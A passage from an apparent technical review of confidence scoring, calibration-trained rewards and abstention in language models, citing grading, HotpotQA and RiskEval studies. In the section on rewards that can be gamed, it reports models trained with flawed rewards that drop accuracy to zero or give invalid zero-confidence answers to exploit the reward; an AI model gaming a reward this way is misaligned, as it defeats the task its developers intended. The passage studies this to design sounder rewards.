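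Strict targets are also sensitive to grading mistakes. If an automatic grader marks 4% of right answers as wrong, a gate that is 98% accurate will appear to be about 94% accurate and miss a 95% target. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked the supposed errors of two models on 100 trivia questions and found that the grader had wrongly rejected four answers from one model and three from the other. Such an answer looks exactly like overconfidence, because the model is sure of it and it is recorded as wrong.

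### The trained head on new questions

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the head, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. Gemma got 65% of these right. Coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even when they chose a new threshold using the new answers, which is the best case. No other score gave coverage above 0.4%.

The head's ranking held up better than its coverage, as the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Part of the lost coverage comes from the lower starting accuracy, since a gate has to remove many more errors to get from 65% to 95% than from 81%. Alves and Vermeersch say their data don't separate this from the change in the scores, but their results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 allow a rough estimate. On the original questions, the head accepted 76% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones, and 95% of the accepted answers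 were correct. If it had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on the new questions, 89% of the accepted answers would have been correct and coverage would have been 56%. The actual figures were 88% and about 47%. So at this threshold, nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from Gemma being wrong more often, while the change in the scores mainly reduced coverage.

Accuracy varied widely across the six datasets behind these averages. With the threshold at 0.5, 94% of accepted answers were correct on a dataset of simple factual passages, where the model might read "Q150 was celebrated in 2009" and be asked when Q150 occurred. On another, where the model may have to compare two dates to say which film came out first, 75% were correct. Someone running this gate would learn about the difference only by checking the accepted answers, because the threshold and the kind of score are the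 same in both cases.

Other researchers have found similar losses. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models of 20 and 30 billion parameters judge whether programs were correct, and tested several ways to predict whether each verdict was right. No method transferred reliably between a set of algorithmic puzzles and a set of practical programming tasks.

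Changing the programming language hurt performance less for one of the models. To find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, Campos and colleagues copied pieces of it from one case into another and checked whether the verdict changed. For that model, a classifier that read only this part had a higher area under the ROC curve than token probability, by 0.11 in the language it was trained on and by 0.09 in a new one. The classifier had no such advantage for the other model.

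A classifier that reads hidden states seems to generalise better to new kinds of questions than one that reads text. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained both types of classifier on trivia questions to predict, before the model answers, whether it will be right. The text-based classifiers did slightly better on trivia, but the one using hidden states did better on every other dataset except school maths. A company with an open model should therefore train its classifier on labelled cases from its own documents, and keep checking a sample of the accepted verdicts as those documents change.

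### Grading student answers

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated grading, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about verbalised confidence. It tested seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model received a question, a student's answer and one item from a marking scheme, and had to decide whether the answer satisfied the item. The answers came from three datasets: long explanations in chemistry, short answers on general science (SciEntsBank) and short answers on electronics (Beetle).

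The researchers compared three confidence scores. For verbalised confidence, the model rated its verdict from 1 to 10. For token probability, they added the probabilities of the different ways to write the chosen verdict, such as "yes" and "Yes". For agreement confidence, they sampled five verdicts and took the share that agreed with the majority. The table shows the averages for the four large models (at least 70 billion parameters).

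| Dataset | Score | ECE | Area under the ROC curve | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Verbalised | 0.150 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| | Token probability | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.0% |
| | Agreement | 0.218 | 0.563 | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Verbalised | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| | Token probability | 0.215 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
| | Agreement | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| Beetle | Verbalised | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
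| | Token probability | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1.2% |
| | Agreement | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |

Verbalised confidence had the lowest ECE on every dataset for both small and large models, and it accepted the most grades from the large models. Agreement did worse and cost five times as much. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore recommend verbalised confidence as the gate for automated grading.

However, a school that wanted 95% accuracy in its automated grades would still need teachers to mark at least four answers in five. At a selective risk of 5%, meaning that 5% of the accepted grades are wrong, the best result was from Llama 3.3 70B on SciEntsBank, where 19.5% of grades could be automated. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figure was 11.5% on the same answers. Both were among the best runs on SciEntsBank, the dataset where the large models were most accurate.

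Those two runs also show that the usual measures are a poor guide to how a model performs under a strict gate. GPT-OSS-120B had the lower ECE (0.081 against 0.117) and the larger area under the ROC curve (0.656 against 0.602), and both models were 79% accurate. Llama still qualified far more grades, presumably because fewer of its mistakes had the very highest scores.

#### Thresholds relative to the scores

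In the study, 86% of all verbalised and token-probability scores were above 0.8, and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. A teacher who set a seemingly strict threshold of 0.8 would send only about one grade in seven to review, although the models got roughly a quarter of the grades wrong. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise choosing a threshold separately for each model and each kind of score, based on where the scores fall. If most scores lie between 0.85 and 1, the useful thresholds are in that range too.

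The advice prevents an obvious mistake, but a threshold that accepts the top fifth of the scores only sets how many grades the teacher has to review, as a capacity rule does. To learn how many of the accepted grades are wrong, the school still has to mark a sample by hand.

It may also be impossible to set a threshold that accepts only the top fifth of grades. A rating from 1 to 10 can take only ten values, which Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues rescaled so that 10 became 1 and 9 became 0.89. If 40% of the grades have a rating of 10, the strictest possible gate accepts 40%. The problem is worse for agreement confidence. All five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases, so even a gate with a threshold of 1 would accept about nine grades in ten.

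### Why the two studies disagree about verbalised confidence

The studies differ in their models, their tasks, how they measure success and how often the models are right.

The choice of measure explains most of the conflicting advice. Verbalised confidence does well by ECE in both studies. It ties for the lowest ECE among eight scores in one and has the lowest among three in the other. It does poorly by area under the ROC curve in both, with 0.57 for Gemma and averages between 0.57 and 0.64 for the graders. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar range, 0.53 to 0.60, for the verbalised confidence of four models, against 0.63 to 0.75 for a separate, calibrated score. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues put ECE first, while Alves and Vermeersch put resolution and coverage first. For a gate, resolution and coverage matter more, because a company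 with labelled cases can repair a high ECE but not a poor ranking.

Coverage still differed at 90% accuracy, where a gate based on verbalised confidence accepted none of Gemma's answers but an average of 31% of the large models' grades on SciEntsBank.

The base rate, meaning how often a model is right, can't account for this gap. Gemma started at 81% accuracy and the graders at 78%, so Gemma needed less improvement. The base rate does affect ECE, which may partly explain why verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.12 to 0.22 for the graders and 0.07 for Gemma. On very hard questions, the base rate can even change which score looks better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on ten-option exam questions that they answered correctly only 16% to 29% of the time. For every model, verbalised confidence had a higher ECE than token probability, by 0.29 to 0.58.

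Larger models seem to be better at rating themselves. In the grading study, where all models graded the same student answers, the average area under the ROC curve was between 0.02 and 0.07 higher for the large models than for the small ones. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) also found that verbalised confidence generally ranked answers better as models grew from 4 to 120 billion parameters. But size doesn't reliably predict how well a particular model rates itself. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.527 on the chemistry answers, below the small models' average of 0.593.

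The choice of model can matter more than its size. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested three small commercial models at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, on 2,100 marking decisions about students' conversations with a maths chatbot. The area under the ROC curve was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which used only three confidence values. Burleigh also simulated a gate that passes low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same company. With Haiku, the combination agreed with human markers almost as well as the larger model did alone, at 76% lower cost. With Flash-Lite, no threshold brought the combination up to the larger model's level of agreement. The Haiku results also show that verbalised confidence can work well on a grading task.

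How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the task. Gemma's verbalised confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 on the dataset of simple factual passages and 0.53, barely above chance, on school reading-comprehension questions. Meyer and colleagues report much higher figures on trivia, 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Those figures rest on 99 questions per model, with nine errors from one and eight from the other, so they could easily change with a new sample. Although the scores ranked answers this well, rewording the request for a rating moved between 4% and 9% of the same answers across a threshold of 0.8.

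The evidence can therefore isolate the effect of the measure, and it shows that the model and the task each make a difference when the other is fixed. It doesn't show how much of the remaining gap in coverage comes from each, because neither study tested Gemma on the student answers or the graders on the SQuAD questions, and the studies worded their requests for confidence differently.

### Scoring each claim separately

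So far each score has applied to a whole answer, which suits a yes-or-no verdict. But suppose an employee asks about the expense policy, and the model replies that dinners are limited to $60 a head, alcohol isn't covered, claims need a receipt, and the deadline is 30 days. If only the deadline is wrong, no one can tell from a score of 0.7 for the whole reply which part to check.

Abbasli and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, score each statement separately. A second language model splits the reply into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own. A verifier, which can be another language model, then scores each claim, and the system can also check how often the claim turns up in other sampled replies. The confidence score is a mixture of the two:

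confidence = α × (share of sampled replies containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (verifier's score),

where held-out data determine α, a number between 0 and 1. Temperature or Platt scaling, also fitted on held-out data, then corrects the scores. A gate could accept the claims that score high, retrieve evidence for doubtful ones and escalate those that remain unclear. In the example, it could pass the first three statements and look up the deadline.

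Abbasli and colleagues propose these actions but did not test them or report coverage at a target accuracy. They measured calibration on trivia questions and on questions that invite misconceptions. The table compares their method's ECE with that of temperature scaling applied to a single score for the whole reply.

| Model | Trivia: whole reply | Trivia: by claim | Misconceptions: whole reply | Misconceptions: by claim |
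|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.066 | 0.419 |

The claim-level score was better in one of the eight comparisons. It also had a low ECE for DeepSeek-R1 on misconceptions, at 0.066 compared with 0.325 for the model's verbalised confidence. On trivia, DeepSeek-R1's verbalised confidence was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.067 compared with 0.087 for the claim-level score. The paper's claim that the method reduces calibration error on factual questions therefore depends heavily on the GPT-4o results.

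Even GPT-4o's result is less useful for a gate than it looks. The ECE fell from 0.096 to 0.006, but the area under the ROC curve also fell, from 0.765 to 0.623, and the Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.208. The claim-level scores matched accuracy more closely but separated true claims from false ones less well, the same combination that made Gemma's verbalised confidence useless as a gate. The best value of α here was 1, so the score was based only on agreement and not on the verifier.

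On questions about misconceptions, GPT-4o made false claims fluently and with high confidence, and the method gave those claims high confidence scores. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need outside evidence or active questioning. A method that cross-examines the model for contradictions had an ECE of 0.112 for GPT-4o on these questions, but it needs about ten model calls per reply.

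The idea should help most in long replies that mix true and false statements, so trivia is probably not the best test of it. In a closer test, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for each claim, and compared the claims with Wikipedia. Of the 88 claims that could be checked against the articles, 83 were right, with an average confidence of 0.919, and five were wrong, with an average of 0.830. One of the five wrong claims had a score of at least 0.90. The wrong claims had lower scores on average, as they should, but five errors are far too few to choose a threshold.

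A program that needs one score for the whole reply also has to combine the claims' scores. Abbasli and colleagues use the mean or the minimum. If the four statements about expenses score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, the mean is 0.84, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though the deadline, at 0.40, is more likely wrong than right. The minimum would fail the threshold. But even the minimum can be too high when a reply contains many claims, as with the ten invoice values in the Box example.

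Abbasli and colleagues estimate that scoring by claim takes about six model calls per reply, not counting the extra samples needed to measure agreement. They suggest first screening replies with a score that takes little computation, then splitting only the suspicious ones into claims. This saves computation on easy replies, but a confidently wrong reply will pass the screen and its claims will never be scored.

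## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Recalibration can correct confidence scores that are too high or too low, but it can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training can in principle do both, because it changes the model that produces the scores. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this by adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the reward used to train reasoning models.

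### Why a correctness reward doesn't teach doubt

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them. In the standard version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose a model is rewarded 1 for a correct verdict on an expense claim and 0 for a wrong one. If its verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.7 whether the model states 70% confidence or 100%, so training doesn't favor the accurate number. "I don't know" also gets 0, so a wild guess does at least as well. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that reward guessing.

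Damani and colleagues use this reward instead:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. With 100% confidence, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

Multiplying out the squares leaves 2pc − c², which equals

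p² − (c − p)².

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability that the answer is correct, p. The average is then p². If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.49, while stating 1 earns 0.40.

When the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the likelier answer. For example, if "outside policy" has a 0.7 chance of being right and "within policy" has a 0.3 chance, the expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.09.

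### Rewards that a model can game

Without the correctness term, the expected reward for honest confidence would be −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model could get the top reward by giving a useless answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

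The penalty can also be too large. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward is safe only if the Brier term has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, an answer that has a 20% chance of being right and is given with 20% confidence gets 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0, which is better. A logarithmic penalty has this flaw at any weight. In a guessing game designed by Damani and colleagues, a model trained with a logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The same penalty did not cause this behaviour on ordinary questions, but Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to exploit a flawed reward selectively on practical datasets.

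Suppose a gate with threshold t gains 1 − t when it accepts a right answer and loses t when it accepts a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging these gains and losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the calibration reward. Training on this reward therefore gives a threshold of 0.3 as much weight as one of 0.975, although the expense company cares only about 0.975.

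Tan and colleagues describe other safe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which tended to produce lower confidence scores in their experiments. One uses the same formula as the payoff in the background section where a wrong answer earns s + ln(1 − s) points. Such a reward may suit the expense gate better, since an error costs 40 times as much as a needless review.

### Results with the calibration reward

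Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

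| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Area under the ROC curve | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

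The correctness reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 percentage points but left the confidence scores useless, because the model stated 90% to 100% confidence for almost every answer. Its ECE of 0.37 is the share of answers it got wrong. The calibration reward gave nearly the same accuracy with far better confidence scores.

The classifier in the table is a second language model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It did almost as well on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets, and a company would have to run both models.

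The classifier did better in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained on 15,000 maths problems. Both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.78 for the classifier and 0.67 for the calibration reward. Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning raised the calibration reward's area to 0.78 too. But it also cut the model's accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model started putting stray numbers in its answers. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

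The models trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence. The analysis helped, but the reward mattered more. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

### Training for the gate

For a gate to work, right answers must score higher than wrong ones, and the calibration reward encourages this only indirectly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models directly to rank answers this way. They measure the ranking by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) as coverage rises from the single most confident answer to all of them. A confident error increases this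 area the most because it counts at almost every level of coverage.

The training method sorts a batch of answers from lowest to highest stated confidence and gives each a weight that grows with its rank. In a batch of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The weight is the reward if the answer is right and the penalty if it is wrong, so a wrong answer at the highest rank is penalized about eight times as much as one at the lowest. The batches used in training had 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions.

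Only the order of the scores affects this reward, so a score of 0.9 needn't mean 90% accuracy. An answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1 times its weight. A higher rank therefore increases the expected reward for any answer that is more likely right than wrong, even one with only a 60% chance of being right.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same HotpotQA questions with each of the three rewards. The table includes the accuracy of the 10% of answers with the highest confidence.

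| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | Accuracy of top 10% | Other datasets: ECE | Accuracy of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.40 | 59.1% |
| Correctness reward | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.46 | 52.6% |
| Calibration reward | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.23 | 53.5% |
| Selection reward | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.28 | 62.0% |

The selection reward produced the best ranking but a higher ECE, which a company with labelled claims could reduce by recalibrating the scores. On the other datasets, the calibration reward halved the untrained model's ECE but made its most confident answers less accurate.

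This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the calibration reward, because Luo and colleagues' training runs may have been weaker in general. Their correctness-trained model got only about half of the standard HotpotQA questions right, compared with 63% for Damani and colleagues' model.

Luo and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA-trained models as gates on medical exam questions, which all three answered with 57% to 59% accuracy. They chose thresholds to reach 75% accuracy among accepted answers on half of the questions, then applied them to the other half. The correctness-trained model couldn't reach the target at any threshold. With the calibration reward, the gate accepted 1.4% of the new questions, and 13 of those 18 answers were right (72.2%). With the selection reward, it accepted 3.0%, and 30 of 38 were right (78.9%). One more right answer would have put the calibration reward above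 the target, so the test is weak evidence about which method meets its target more reliably. Neither method could automate much of this task, because the gates accepted so few questions.

Agreement confidence did better than either kind of trained confidence statement. When Luo and colleagues scored the correctness-trained model's answers by agreement among eight samples, the top 10% on HotpotQA were 78.5% accurate, against 66.0% for stated confidence after training with the selection reward. On the other datasets, the figures were 71.8% and 62.0%. A company that can run eight samples per claim might therefore filter claims more accurately without training the model to state its confidence. Using agreement in the selection reward as well raised the HotpotQA figure to 82.0%.

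### Correcting the reward model

The calibration and selection rewards both require each answer to be checked automatically. Preference tuning doesn't, but Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that its reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. The bias appeared even when two copies of a bad response differed only in their stated confidence.

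To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues made two versions of each response in the preference data, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence. They fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred response in each pair and low confidence on the rejected one, then used it to train the language model as usual. The method needs no answer key, so developers can apply it to ordinary chat data.

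It reduced the ECE, but often without helping a gate, because the score got no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For Mistral 7B on science questions, the ECE fell from 0.097 with ordinary preference tuning to 0.011, but the area under the ROC curve also fell, from 0.55 to 0.51. Accuracy was about 89% both times. The corrected model's score is almost as uninformative as the constant 0.90 in the expense example. For Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.12 and the area under the curve from 0.58 to 0.56.

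### Other models and other groups

Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with two more models. Using the calibration reward instead of the correctness reward lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. The area under the ROC curve was 0.58 for both models, well below the 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Luo and colleagues independently confirmed that the reward lowers calibration error, but not that it separates right answers from wrong ones. On questions that all three of their trained models got right, the calibration-trained model stated an average confidence of 0.45, compared with 0.39 on questions that all three got wrong. The model trained with the selection reward averaged 0.89 and 0.52, respectively.

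*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar problem with the calibration reward and two related methods. ECE and the Brier score improved during training, but the area under the ROC curve got worse. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, so reinforcement learning had little to compare. Fine-tuning the models to use a wider range of values before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and ranking.

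Damani, Luo and their colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters in all their successful runs. An attempt with the larger Qwen3-14B failed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that several configurations of a similar reward left the stated confidence unchanged. In the longest run, it stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned, so they show that the method can be hard to get working but don't establish that it fails on larger models. TypeSafe, which sells a model that returns probabilities directly, says it also uses reinforcement learning for calibration, but according to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) it has not published the details.

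### When the questions change

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn how often it is right on the training questions rather than how to recognise its own errors. Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, but it rose to 0.21 on other datasets. That was still less than half the error of the correctness-trained model, though they acknowledge that the error is often high in absolute terms. Their model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

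Luo and colleagues' results for individual datasets strengthen the objection. The table compares the untrained model with the one trained on HotpotQA using the calibration reward. The last column gives the trained model's accuracy on the more confident half of its answers.

| Dataset | ECE before training | ECE after training | Accuracy of top half after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 91.7% |
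| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 84.1% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.37 | 0.09 | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 46.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 11.5% |

The model is well calibrated on datasets where it is right about half the time and poorly calibrated on much easier or harder ones, as it would be if it stated roughly 50% confidence on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, where it is right about nine times in ten, a calibration error of 0.40 can only come from scores that are too low. On SimpleQA, where its accuracy is low, an error of 0.36 means that the scores are far too high. The model trained by Damani and colleagues seems to have learned more than to give the same score everywhere, since on new datasets it used the full range of scores and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.68.

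The selection reward doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. When Luo and colleagues trained with 32 questions per batch instead of 48, the results on HotpotQA hardly changed, but the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on the two maths datasets. The calibration reward had scored 0.37.

If a model assigned 50% confidence to every claim, it would fail safely for the expense company, because every claim would go to review. It would cost the company much more if the model learned to assign 98% to easy claims and kept doing so on harder ones.

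## Letting the model decide when to answer

Instead of asking for a score, a company could tell the model what an error costs, or what threshold to use, and let it decide whether to give a verdict or hand the claim to a person. This is a model-set threshold even if the company writes the number in the prompt, because the model applies it and the program receives only the decision.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

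The best-known proposal of this kind, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always does at least as well as abstaining, even when p is 1 in 365. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

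If two models have the same knowledge but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on the leaderboard. Developers who train for test scores will therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains errors.

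Grading matters because pre-training leaves every model with gaps in its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a well-calibrated pre-trained model is asked for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A finished product could avoid these errors by abstaining, but ordinary grading discourages that.

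Their remedy is to add an instruction to each test question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. As the background section showed, answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above t, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

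Exams such as the SAT once deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold too, in the main benchmarks as well as in specialised tests of hallucination. If a test doesn't state its threshold, a cautious model loses when the penalty for errors is small, and a bold one loses when it is large. If the test does state it, a single model can adapt and score best at every threshold.

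They call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a confidence score. The paper leaves open whether existing models have this ability. It also argues from incentives rather than from an experiment, so it doesn't show how much the new grading would change a model trained on it.

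### Ten models and a rising penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to a stated penalty for wrong answers. In their test, RiskEval, they told each model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. The model then answered or abstained, and stated its confidence. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 but never told the model the confidence threshold this implies, λ/(1 + λ).

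They ran ten models on three benchmarks: extremely hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school maths problems from GSM8K. For HLE and GSM8K they used 128 questions at each penalty. A separate language model graded the answers.

Two of their measures compare the model's decision with its stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model followed the threshold rule at that confidence. Regret is the number of points the model should expect to lose, given its stated confidence, by departing from the rule. For example, a model that is 60% confident and faces a penalty of λ = 9 should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering. Abstaining earns 0, so answering has a regret of 3. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.3, which is also the distance between the model's confidence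 of 0.6 and the threshold of 0.9.

The models abstained only slightly more often as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence and accuracy hardly changed either, so they weren't becoming more careful in some other way. The table shows the results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Normalised utility is the average number of points per question, also divided by 1 + λ. The last column shows what each model would have earned if a program had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence.

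| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Utility, own decisions | Utility, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
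| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 0.79 | 27% | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.88 | 0.85 | 37% | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 18% | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

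The outside rule helped every model, and GPT-5-nano most of all. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models fail to act on. But a program that never answered would have scored 0, which is better than all ten results in the last column. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 0.51, and a penalty of 10 requires a confidence of 0.91, so the rule withheld nearly all its answers. The gain came from abstaining. The stated confidence did little to identify answers worth giving, as would be expected with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85.

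Regret is also a misleading way to compare these models, because it treats their stated confidence as accurate. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret even though it broke the rule on about half of the questions. It was so overconfident that when it broke the rule, its stated confidence was usually only slightly below the threshold. GPT-5-nano reported the most uncertainty and had the highest regret.

The GPQA results are better evidence that models ignore the penalty. GPT-5-nano was fairly well calibrated on GPQA, with an average confidence of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.09. At penalties of 10 and above, it should have abstained on almost every question, but it followed the rule on only 0.5% of them, so it must have answered nearly all. Its utility was −0.274.

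On school maths, ignoring the rule did no harm. GPT-5-nano stated 81% confidence on average but was right about 97% of the time, so the rule, which relies on stated confidence, would have withheld many correct answers. Averaged over all penalties, applying it would have lowered the model's utility slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, since it told them to "provide your best answer" before stating their confidence. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This change made almost no difference, but the new prompt still included the request for a best answer.

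### Evidence that models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other open models in four phases on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded two scores for each answer, a token-probability confidence corrected by temperature scaling and a verbalised confidence. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-probability confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o abstained half the time when this confidence was about 77%.

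GPT-4o was therefore using something like a threshold, but with little benefit. Without the option to abstain, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, so it lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about one and a half times the credit for a right one.

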